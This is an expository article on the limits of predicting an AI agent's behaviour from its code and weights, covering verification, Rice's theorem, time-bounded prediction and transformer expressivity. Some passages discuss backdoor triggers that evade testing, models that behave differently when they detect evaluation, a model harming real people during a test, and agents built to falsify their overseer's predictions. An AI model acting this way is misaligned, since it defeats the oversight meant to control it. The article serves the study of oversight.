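# How far an overseer can predict an AI agent's choices without running it

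## What predicting an agent without running it means

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or paying a bill, mostly without a person approving each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and the people who deploy them learn what they do mostly by running them. Predicting an agent without running it means working out its behaviour from its code and its weights, the numbers set in the model during training.

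A company might use an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads each invoice and the related mail, looks up the supplier, and can call a tool that approves a payment. Under the company's rules, it may not approve payments above 1,000 dollars. An auditor has a full copy of the agent's weights and all the software around them. Before the agent gets access to a bank account, the auditor wants to know whether it will ever break this rule.

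Agents like this exist. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers four protocols through which agents pay on someone's behalf. In one of them, a signed mandate records the authority the owner has delegated. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a benchmark built on a simulated bank whose payment agent works under similar limits. In one configuration, the limits are 1,000 dollars and a single approved recipient.

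The overseer is the person, institution or program trying to predict what an agent will do, in this case the auditor. The model supplies the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. (A company's "payment policy" is something different, so it is called "payment rules" here.) Everything else in the agent is the harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and calls it in a loop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what information the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state and when a run may stop.

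The split matters because an oversized payment can fail in two places. The model can decline to request it, as Uchibeke notes, or something between the model and the tool can block it. Suppose the harness contains a few lines that reject any amount above 1,000 dollars, and the agent has no other route to the bank. The auditor can answer the question by reading those lines, whatever the weights contain. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the answer depends on the weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which analyses add-on "skills" for agents, draws the same boundary. Its guarantees cover a skill's code, configuration and metadata, but not the language model's output.

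### One input, a set of inputs, an open-ended run

"Will it ever approve more than 1,000 dollars?" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest version concerns one invoice that already lies on the auditor's desk. A neural network is a fixed chain of calculations. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer $i$ computes

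$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's numbers $z_{i-1}$ by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a list of constants $b_i$, and applies a simple function $\sigma_i$, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. Computing every layer in order, from first to last, is called a forward pass. If the policy is a network that outputs an amount, one forward pass gives the auditor the answer. A language model needs a pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and the harness usually picks tokens partly at random, so the auditor must also fix the random choices or accept probabilities instead of a single answer. In both cases the auditor is running the agent, even if they disconnect the payment tool first to make the run safer.

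Now let the question cover every invoice the company might plausibly receive: any listed supplier, any amount up to 100,000 dollars, any text in the memo field. Liu and colleagues write questions of this form as

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \Rightarrow f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of inputs under consideration and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of acceptable outputs, here all amounts up to 1,000 dollars. Forward passes no longer suffice. A memo of 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can take $27^{100}$ forms, which is more than $10^{143}$. The auditor needs an argument that handles all of them at once.

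Prediction is hardest for an open-ended run, where agent and environment form a closed loop with no fixed number of steps and each action changes the next observation. The agent approves a payment, the balance falls, the supplier writes back, the agent saves a note to its memory, and its next observation contains the consequences of all this. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) adds that an agent, unlike most ordinary programs, may revise its own memory, plans, instructions or generated code while it works, so the system being analysed may change during the run. Some failures are also visible only across the whole run. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent adds items one at a time, each in line with the user's wishes, until the total exceeds the budget. The invoice agent could fail in a similar way by paying a bill of 1,400 dollars in two instalments of 700.

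A proof about a set of inputs can settle the open-ended case for the limit on single payments, provided the set contains every observation the agent could ever receive. No run could then include a violation. But such a set also contains many absurd inputs that no real run would produce. A trained policy may well fail on one of them, which rules out the proof even if the agent would have kept to the limit in every real run. A proof about single payments is not enough for a cap on the day's total, because a 700-dollar payment may be within the cap at nine in the morning but exceed it by noon, after other payments.

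### Static analysis, testing and reading activations

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program from its text or weights without executing it on concrete inputs, while testing means executing it on chosen inputs and watching what happens. Barke and Murali divide the analysis of agents "along the execution boundary". Their static side covers whatever exists before the agent starts: prompts, tool descriptions, memory settings, and the structure of the workflow. In their refund example, a static checker checks whether the agent could reach the refund tool before any step has established that the returned goods arrived. A warning means that the configuration permits a bad execution, not that one has occurred.

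Reading a model's activations is not static analysis by this definition, though it can look like it. Activations are the intermediate values, the $z_i$ above, that a network's layers produce on some input. Researchers learn a good deal from them. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as their input, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. But activations do not exist until somebody supplies an input and computes a forward pass, and they describe the computation on that input only. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives this as the reason for trying to work from the weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens that approach to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

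Testing is the obvious approach, and a sensible auditor will do a lot of it, but it has some well-known limitations.

The bad behaviour may be rare. If the agent breaks the limit on one invoice in a million, a test on ten thousand randomly chosen invoices will miss the problem about 99 times in 100. Bad behaviour is even harder to find when someone has planted it on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For instance, a certain code in the memo field might make the agent approve any amount. A tester who does not know the code has almost no chance of typing it. Kabra and colleagues point out that activations do not easily help, because the overseer would have to know the trigger already to produce the activations that reveal it.

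Tests can also do damage, because a test actually runs the agent and may not fully contain it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which a model under evaluation took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, the tendency of some models to notice cues that they are being tested and respond differently. An agent that keeps to the limit whenever the invoices look invented will pass every test that uses invented invoices. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Because the weights are the same in the test and on the job, an argument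 from the weights avoids this problem, as long as it covers the inputs the agent will meet on the job.

### Making the question precise

No tool can check "will it approve too much?" until the question is turned into a specification, a precise statement of the inputs considered and the behaviour required on them. A specification for the payment agent might require that, for every invoice from a listed supplier with an amount between 0 and 100,000 dollars and a memo of at most 100 characters, the agent approves at most 1,000 dollars. Proving that the agent meets this specification would prove nothing more, and the agent could still send 900 dollars to a thief. Barke and Murali describe an email agent whose specification lets it reply to a message after reading it. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then replies has satisfied the specification, because it contains no rule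 about passwords.

The payment limit is a semantic property, meaning a property of what a program does rather than how it is written. "No approved payment exceeds 1,000 dollars" describes behaviour, and it can be true of two agents with entirely different code. "The harness contains the number 1000" is a fact about the text, which a quick search can check. Nearly everything an overseer cares about is semantic, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding such properties of arbitrary programs.

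An analysis is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false, though it may answer "unknown". It is complete if it proves every property that is true. Neither is much use alone, since a tool that answers "unknown" to every question about the payment agent is sound, and a tool that always answers "the limit holds" is complete. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, observes that designers of static analyses generally aim for soundness and often give up completeness from the start. This priority seems right for the auditor, because a false proof could lose the company its money, while a missing one causes delay.

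Sound tools often compute an over-approximation, a set certain to contain everything the program can do and possibly more. Abstract interpretation is the general theory of how to build such sets. Suppose the agent's largest approval on any invoice in the specification is 900 dollars. A tool that computes a range of 0 to 950 dollars has proved that the agent stays within the 1,000-dollar limit. If the tool instead computes 0 to 1,400, the bound is still true, but the tool cannot determine whether the agent could approve amounts above 1,000 or whether the approximation added them. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) attributes such false positives to over-approximation and notes that they may concern impossible executions.

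The bound "0 to 40 million" is true but vacuous, meaning it is too loose to rule out any action of interest. This can happen even with tiny programs. Monniaux gives a loop whose counter climbs from 0 and returns to 0 once it passes 42, and the claim to prove is that the counter stays below 1,000. A person can easily see that the claim holds, but the textbook interval method widens its estimate to "0 or anything above" and can't prove the claim even after a standard refinement step.

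### Proved, refuted, unknown, wrong

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a network or program meets a specification. When the auditor gives it a specification, the attempt can end in four ways. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for such tools scores each outcome. Each entry in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit.

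| Outcome | With the payment agent | What the auditor can conclude | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | No invoice in the specification leads to an approval above 1,000 dollars | The limit holds on those invoices | 10 |
| Refuted | The tool produces an invoice on which the agent approves 1,400 dollars | The limit fails, and here is how | 10 |
| Unknown | The tool runs out of time, or its bound is too loose | Nothing about the agent | 0 |
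| Wrong | The tool reports a proof although a violating invoice exists, or reports a violation that is not one | Nothing, though the auditor will believe otherwise | −150 |

In the competition's scoring, one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. This makes sense because an auditor cannot tell a wrong proof from a right one. Refutations are easier to trust because anyone can run the network on the offending invoice and look at the amount. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Static analysis therefore still relies on running the network when a single known input is enough to settle the question.

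A verifier without bugs can still give a wrong answer, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network in arithmetic of limited precision. The results can differ near a boundary. For example, an agent whose largest approval is 1,000 dollars in exact arithmetic might output 1,000.00003 on a given machine. Ladner and colleagues put a counterexample in a separate category if its output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample still earns full points, but it cannot count against another tool's proof.

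Several kinds of evidence bear on the auditor's question, and each establishes something different. Impossibility proofs show that no single method can answer it for every program, but they leave open whether this agent is an easy case. Hardness proofs show how much computation the worst cases require when some method can answer the question. Sound analyses can determine whether a given network meets a specification, over single decisions or sequences of them. Estimates made from the weights can indicate how often the agent would overpay, but with no guarantee of accuracy. Work on programs that read one another's code concerns commitments, which are promises fixed in a policy's code to act in a stated way under stated conditions, such as paying once the goods arrive. Audits of deployed agents can show what the harness permits, which may be all the auditor needs if the harness itself enforces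 the 1,000-dollar limit.

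## Proofs that no general predictor exists

No auditing tool can take the code of any agent, together with a question such as "will it ever approve more than 1,000 dollars?", and always return a correct yes or no. The proofs build on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. They take only a few lines each and are worth following in full, because people have used them to draw conclusions about AI that they do not support.

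Turing's theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to decide, given the text of any program and any input, whether the program halts (eventually finishes running) on that input. Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can always finish and give the right answer. A yes-or-no question that no algorithm answers correctly in every case is called undecidable.

Suppose a program $D$ solved the halting problem. Then anyone could write a program $G$ that takes a program's text as input and uses $D$ to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. $G$ then does the opposite of what $D$ predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "it halts" and stopping if the prediction is "it runs forever". When $G$ is given its own text, $D$'s prediction about $G$ is wrong either way, so $D$ does not exist.

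Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt. But no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever, because it might halt on the next step.

### The button and Rice's theorem

Consider an agent that can press a button. Pick any program $P$, with its input built in, and write an agent $A_P$ that runs $P$ and then, when $P$ finishes, presses the button. $P$ runs in isolation and cannot press the button itself, so

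$$A_P \text{ presses the button} \iff P \text{ halts}$$

Suppose a predictor could tell, for every agent, whether it will ever press a button. To find out whether a program $P$ halts, one could mechanically write an agent $A_P$ that runs $P$ and presses the button once $P$ halts, then pass the text of $A_P$ to the predictor. Nobody would have to run $P$ or $A_P$. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the predictor cannot exist. The same argument applies if the agent approves a payment instead of pressing a button.

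$P$ can be a short, readable program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, holds that no such number exists, so certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture. In the paper's simulations, the program passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

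Rice's theorem extends the result from buttons to behaviour in general. A semantic property is a property of what a program does, and it is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm correctly determines, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof reuses the button construction. Let $E$ be a program that runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. Assume that $E$ lacks the property. (If $E$ has it, the same argument applies to the opposite property, and an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Let $B$ be a program that has the property, and for any program $P$, let $C_P$ be a program that runs $P$, discards the result, and then runs $B$. If $P$ halts, $C_P$ computes exactly what $B$ computes and has the property. If $P$ never halts,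 $C_P$ computes exactly what $E$ computes and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether $P$ halts.

Rice's theorem shows that every such property is undecidable, but some are harder for an overseer to check than others. Pérez-Acle asks which facts about an agent's visible actions finite evidence can establish. If the agent breaks the 1,000-dollar limit, a record of the run up to that payment proves it, but no procedure can prove compliance for every agent that keeps to the limit forever. For the requirement that the agent eventually answer every supplier, finite evidence can't in general establish either compliance or violation, because a supplier who is still waiting may be answered later, and answering one supplier doesn't show that the next will be answered. The same holds for the requirement that published output not depend on a secret. A commitment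 to pay whenever goods arrive, with no deadline, also belongs to this harder kind, since it resembles the requirement to answer every supplier.

### An agent that does the opposite

The button argument shows that every predictor fails somewhere, and another construction produces a specific agent on which a given predictor fails. For any program $D$ that always finishes and predicts whether an agent will press the button, we can write an agent that runs $D$ on the agent's own code, presses the button if $D$ predicts that it won't, and otherwise does nothing, so $D$'s prediction about this agent is wrong.

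The agent needs access to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can have this access, and in practice a program can often just read its own file.

With a small change, the argument also applies to sound tools that may answer "unknown". Suppose the agent presses the button if and only if the tool proves that the agent never will. A sound tool can't produce that proof, because the agent would then press the button and make the proved claim false. So the agent never presses the button, and the tool fails to certify a safe agent. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that the agent is safe, and a stronger tool could prove it, but the stronger tool would fail in the same way on an agent built around it.

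These agents are also small. Pérez-Acle shows that for a sound checker whose code has $n$ bits, the safe program it misses has about $n$ bits plus a constant. He built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, in each case by adding a wrapper of fewer than 950 characters to the checker.

Real overseers usually care about a limited period, so suppose the question is whether the agent presses the button within its first $T$ steps. This question is decidable, since the overseer can run the agent for $T$ steps and look. Could a clever predictor get the answer much faster by reading the code? Sometimes it could, but not for every agent. Let $t$ be the number of steps the predictor needs for the agent that does the opposite. Running the predictor costs the agent $ct$ steps, where $c$ is the overhead of running one program inside another, and reading the answer and acting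 on it takes $k$ more. If $ct + k \le T$, the agent acts in time and the prediction is wrong. A predictor that is right about every agent must therefore satisfy

$$t > \frac{T-k}{c}$$

A predictor limited to $T$ steps fails on some agent that has somewhat more, $cT + k$ steps. The agent's code barely grows with $T$, since it only has to store the number. An always-correct predictor may therefore need a billion steps for an agent whose code is a few hundred characters long.

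Pérez-Acle ran this contest with eight predictors, each against the agent written for it, and budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The predictor that simulated the agent for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every budget, including one that simulated the agent for half the budget, one that searched its code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin. The agent facing the half-budget predictor acted two steps after the prediction. In the worst case, therefore, an always-correct check before deployment can't be much faster than running the agent in a sandbox for the same period.

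### Attempts to escape

Keeping a prediction secret doesn't help if the agent has the predictor's code and enough computing time to run it, because the agent can then compute the prediction itself. An agent that lacks either can't reliably do the opposite of what is predicted, so keeping the predictor private and limiting the agent's computing time offer some protection. Neither measure protects against the button argument, because $A_P$ contains no predictor and doesn't react to one.

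In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventing an AI system from running its own predictor or from knowing its own source code. They doubt that anyone knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one fairly simple thing. Their doubt seems too pessimistic about present-day agents, because a harness can deny a model access to its own weights and cap its computing time. This protection lasts as long as the harness enforces those limits.

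Another option is to give the overseer more computing power than the agent. This works for a fixed period, as the time-bounded theorem allows, but the overseer then predicts the agent by running it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, add that checking the overseer's larger computer would require a still larger one, and so on.

Without a fixed period, the number of steps needed to predict whether an agent will press the button can grow exponentially with its memory. An agent with $m$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^m$ states. If it has not pressed the button after $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never press it. The question is therefore decidable for every real machine, but an agent with only 300 bits of memory has up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct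 checker must take on the order of $2^m$ steps on some of these agents. The checker must also have at least about as much memory as the agents it checks.

Letting the predictor flip coins doesn't help either. Suppose a coin-flipping predictor gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program. Then an ordinary algorithm could try all sequences of coin flips up to some length, add up the probability of the sequences that lead to each answer, and increase the length until one answer's total exceeds 1/2. The wrong answer's total can never exceed 1/3, so the algorithm would always finish with the right answer, which contradicts undecidability.

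With a time limit, a short calculation covers the case. Suppose the predictor answers "it will press" with probability $q$. The agent runs the predictor once with coin flips of its own and does the opposite, so it presses with probability $1-q$. The prediction then comes true with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The predictor does no better on this agent than somebody tossing a fair coin.

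### Arbitrary programs and particular agents

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the button with an operation that harms humans. It assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and concludes that no algorithm can guarantee its containment. Some journalists went further and reported that the paper had shown safe advanced AI to be impossible.

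In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden point out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas an engineer wants to know about one program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. *On Controllability of AI* had briefly made the same point in its 2020 discussion of containment, noting that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

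The same misunderstanding appears in discussions of agents that read one another's code. In the forum question *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, the poster asks how one agent could learn anything from another's source code, given the theorem. One reply mentions the programming languages Idris and Coq, whose type systems are meant to ensure that any program they accept will halt. These systems also reject some programs that do halt, and programmers have to rewrite them. An agent that wants others to trust its commitments could likewise choose to be written in a form that others can check.

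Undecidability never applies to a single yes-or-no question about a single agent, because some algorithm always gives the correct answer. It is either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no", and the difficulty is knowing which. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. The theorems don't imply this, because a system able to run every program might only ever run harmless ones.

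Gödel's work yields a narrower limit, which applies to particular, rather contrived agents. One such agent searches through all the proofs in a system of rules strong enough for arithmetic and presses a button if it finds a contradiction. If the rules are consistent, the agent never presses the button. But Gödel showed that consistent rules of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so an overseer who relies on these rules alone can never prove that the agent won't press it.

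Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular programs, and held that restricting programs and inputs would make a superintelligence useless for hard problems such as epidemics. The CSER response is that an AI can be engineered not to run arbitrary subroutines, and doesn't need them to do useful work. This is persuasive for a fixed program, but less so for agents that write and execute code. Suppose the invoice agent runs a reconciliation script attached by the supplier, and approves the payment when the script finishes. That agent is $A_P$, with $P$ chosen by the supplier, and no auditor's tool can decide for every script whether the payment will go through. A time limit on scripts makes the question decidable, and a hard limit in the harness keeps the payment below 1,000 dollars whatever the script does.

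### Alignment as a property to verify

Melo and colleagues apply the argument to alignment, which they define using a judge function $J(i,o)$ that returns "true" if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$ and "false" otherwise. A model $M$ is aligned if $J(i, M(i))$ is true for every input $i$. They prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no verifier given the code of an arbitrary model and of the judge can always determine correctly whether the model is aligned. The argument applies to AI models because they are programs. The authors illustrate the result with a model that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier's result implies.

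Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved to be aligned, using operations that preserve alignment, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. A feedforward neural network always finishes its calculation, and if its input has $L$ bits, checking all $2^L$ inputs would in principle show whether it is aligned. A design that needs less computation runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless default when the judge rejects it. The code that blocks payments above 1,000 dollars works this way. Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can disappear once the model runs in a loop, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

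Melo, Máximo and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2025 under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Halting alone does not resolve it, as an example from Pérez-Acle shows. On input $n$, a program runs another program $P$ for $n$ steps and outputs 1 if $P$ has finished by then and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 exactly when $P$ never halts, so whether it always outputs 0 is undecidable. Melo and colleagues' neural network avoids this problem because its inputs also have a fixed length, and a verifier needs both guaranteed halting and fixed-length inputs.

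Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the problem to finite machines does not solve it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. The argument rests on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The conclusion is mathematically correct, but an auditor has one agent on known hardware. The question about all configurations matters only if nobody can bound the configurations the agent might move to, and any such bound makes the question decidable again.

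Gumbau Mezquita's more original claim concerns systems that rewrite themselves. A computable function $\Phi$ takes the code $x$ of a system and returns the code $\Phi(x)$ of its next version, whose behavior depends only on the current version's behavior. Safety can be any non-trivial semantic property, provided that a silent program, one that never outputs anything, counts as unsafe. Suppose that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe system unsafe and leaves the silent program unsafe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under $\Phi$.

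The paper infers that no algorithm can determine whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a system is "safe" if it produces an output on every input, and $\Phi$ turns every system into one that produces no output on any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current version is safe, which is the original problem.

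The conclusion does hold for other kinds of self-modification. Suppose the current agent only outputs the text of some program $P$, and its next version runs $P$ and then presses the button. The current agent is safe, but the next version is safe exactly when $P$ never halts. So an overseer can't in general approve self-modifications by looking at the agent's current behaviour. But a system that keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only systems that have stopped changing can. For example, an invoice agent could keep changing how it reads mail and words its replies while subject to a payment limit that it can't modify.

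The paper also argues that a supervising AI would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would be just as hard to verify. This overlooks that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In proof-carrying code, a long-established technique and one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program comes with a proof of its safety and a small, simple checker inspects the proof, so the system that found the proof need not be trustworthy.

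### A trilemma, partly about testing

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) also considers time limits and testing. It studies verification procedures that label each system "aligned" or "unaligned". A procedure is sound if every system it labels "aligned" is aligned, and complete if it labels every aligned system "aligned". It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system, which roughly means that it remains practical for large systems. The paper's trilemma is that no procedure can have all three properties, although any two are possible together.

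Agarwal gives two reasons, one about computation and one about evidence. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out any sound and complete procedure for checking alignment, however slow. Such procedures exist for ordinary feedforward networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so none of them is fast in every case under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The second reason is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will agree with an aligned one on all of them.

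The argument about evidence assumes that the procedure learns about the system only by testing it. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries nothing in that gap can't tell them apart. An overseer who has the weights can read off $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05.

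Agarwal's "statistical barrier", the argument about evidence, applies to testing and not to static analysis. An experiment in the same paper shows this, though that was not its purpose. A sound tool used the weights of a small network to certify a region that contains infinitely many inputs and covers 49 percent of the target area. The trilemma still holds, because the hardness of sound and complete verification is enough to establish it.

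Results like these now serve as premises in broader arguments. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but concedes that worst-case results don't mean that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Does alignment presuppose prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting argument does not settle whether a particular system can be predicted. They observe that, by the same reasoning, no general method can recognise calculators, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Their own argument is about individual systems.

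The paper begins by claiming that solving alignment requires solving prediction first. It argues that knowing an AI's goals would not avoid the need for prediction, even though one can expect a strong Go program to win without knowing its next move. If "goals" is shorthand for what the system tends to do, then knowing them is already a prediction. If the system picks up goals in training, finding out which ones also takes prediction. Goals that engineers write directly into the system would be informative, but the paper identifies no realistic way to do this with current methods. The claim seems right and fairly modest. To call an agent safe, an overseer must know something about what it will do, though perhaps only that its payments stay below a limit.

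Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that highly intelligent systems can't be predicted with certainty. Their premise is that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a safety predictor for the system existed, it would be simpler than the system, so the system could run it and learn in advance how its deliberation about harmful actions would end. This would contradict the premise, so they conclude that no such predictor exists. They present the premise as an intuition, not a theorem. They also concede that the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions, which people make about themselves all the time.

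The intuition fails for the kind of prediction an overseer needs. The essay calls a system safe if the results of running it fall within a target set. An invoice agent that can read its harness may know for certain, before it considers an invoice, that no payment above 1,000 dollars will result, and still not know whether it will approve 400 dollars, approve 900, or reject the invoice. Knowing a prediction causes a problem only when the agent can act on it in a way that makes it false, as the agent that does the opposite can. The invoice agent can't do this, because the harness blocks any payment above the limit.

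### How much room the theorems leave

The theorems cover the worst case and don't indicate how common it is. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine and found that 1.6 percent of those he could classify ever performed the forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed 30 percent of the violators among the longest programs, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, and sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them for safety. Random instruction sequences are a poor model of AI agents, so these numbers are not failure rates for agents. They do suggest that difficult cases mostly arise when a person or system constructs them. Averages therefore offer little reassurance to an overseer who suspects that a capable adversary wrote an agent's code.

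An overseer also doesn't have to classify every agent. Pérez-Acle describes the task with three sets: $O$, the programs the overseer is obliged to admit, $P$, all the programs that are in fact safe, and $A$, the programs the overseer does admit. What the overseer needs is

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

The set $A$ may leave out any number of safe programs as long as nobody is obliged to admit them. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, admits only small extension programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, instead forces every run to end by charging for each step and stopping the program when its budget runs out. For the company with the invoice agent, $O$ may contain only one program, which the developers can rewrite until the tool accepts it.

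Rice's theorem may not apply to the model inside the agent. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they cannot run arbitrary programs in the strict sense the theorem requires. Questions about a single output of such a model are decidable, and the auditor is limited by the computation needed to answer them.

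## How hard prediction is for neural networks and agents built on them

The original undecidability proofs apply to systems that can run every program. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine (the simple abstract computer in Turing's proof), some member of the class computes the same results. The proofs apply to an invoice agent mostly because of the loop in its harness.

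### Networks, transformers and loops

A feed-forward network, a plain chain of layers, can't run every program because it carries out the same number of operations on every input and then stops. Questions about it are decidable even when the inputs are real numbers and therefore infinitely many. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows why for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. On any input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. Once we fix the pattern of which ReLUs output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a fast standard method for systems of linear inequalities, then determines whether any allowed input fits that pattern and leads to a forbidden output. A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ patterns, so we can settle the question by checking them all.

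Transformers, the networks inside current language models, are a less clear-cut case. In theory they accept text of any length, and they can write intermediate steps (chain of thought) and read them back. Their central operation is attention, in which each position in the text assigns weights to other positions and takes a weighted average of the numbers stored there.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but beyond some length the transformer can no longer give each sum its own answer. It keeps a fixed number of decimals, so it has only finitely many values for marking a token's position, and these eventually repeat. The attention weight on one token among very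 many also rounds to zero.

Exact arithmetic would not remove the problem entirely. For a transformer with $L$ layers and an input of $n$ tokens, Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token other than the last moves the output scores by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the transformer. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows, yet one changed digit can change the answer to a sum. A transformer that must prefer the correct token by some fixed margin therefore fails on some long inputs. Whether exact transformers are Turing-complete without such a margin is a question the paper leaves open.

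In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. Softmax is the usual formula for turning attention scores into weights that add up to one. Their transformer imitates a counter machine, a primitive computer that can only raise and lower a few counters and test whether they are zero, yet can run any program. The transformer writes one token per step and uses attention to count the tokens so far.

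The two results rest on different assumptions. The bound above requires limited attention scores and components without jumps. Jiang and colleagues multiply the scores by $\log n$, which lets a single token keep its influence in a long text, and they allow units that jump from 0 to 1. They also add encodings that depend on the distance between two tokens, to handle arbitrary inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that this construction needs exponentially many steps and a number of bits of precision that grows in proportion to the program's running time.

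Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to real models because it uses softmax attention and rounds heavily. However, it needs a new transformer for each time limit, with depth and width that grow with the logarithm of the limit. A common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They wrote software that compiles Turing machines into working transformers and tested it on random machines.

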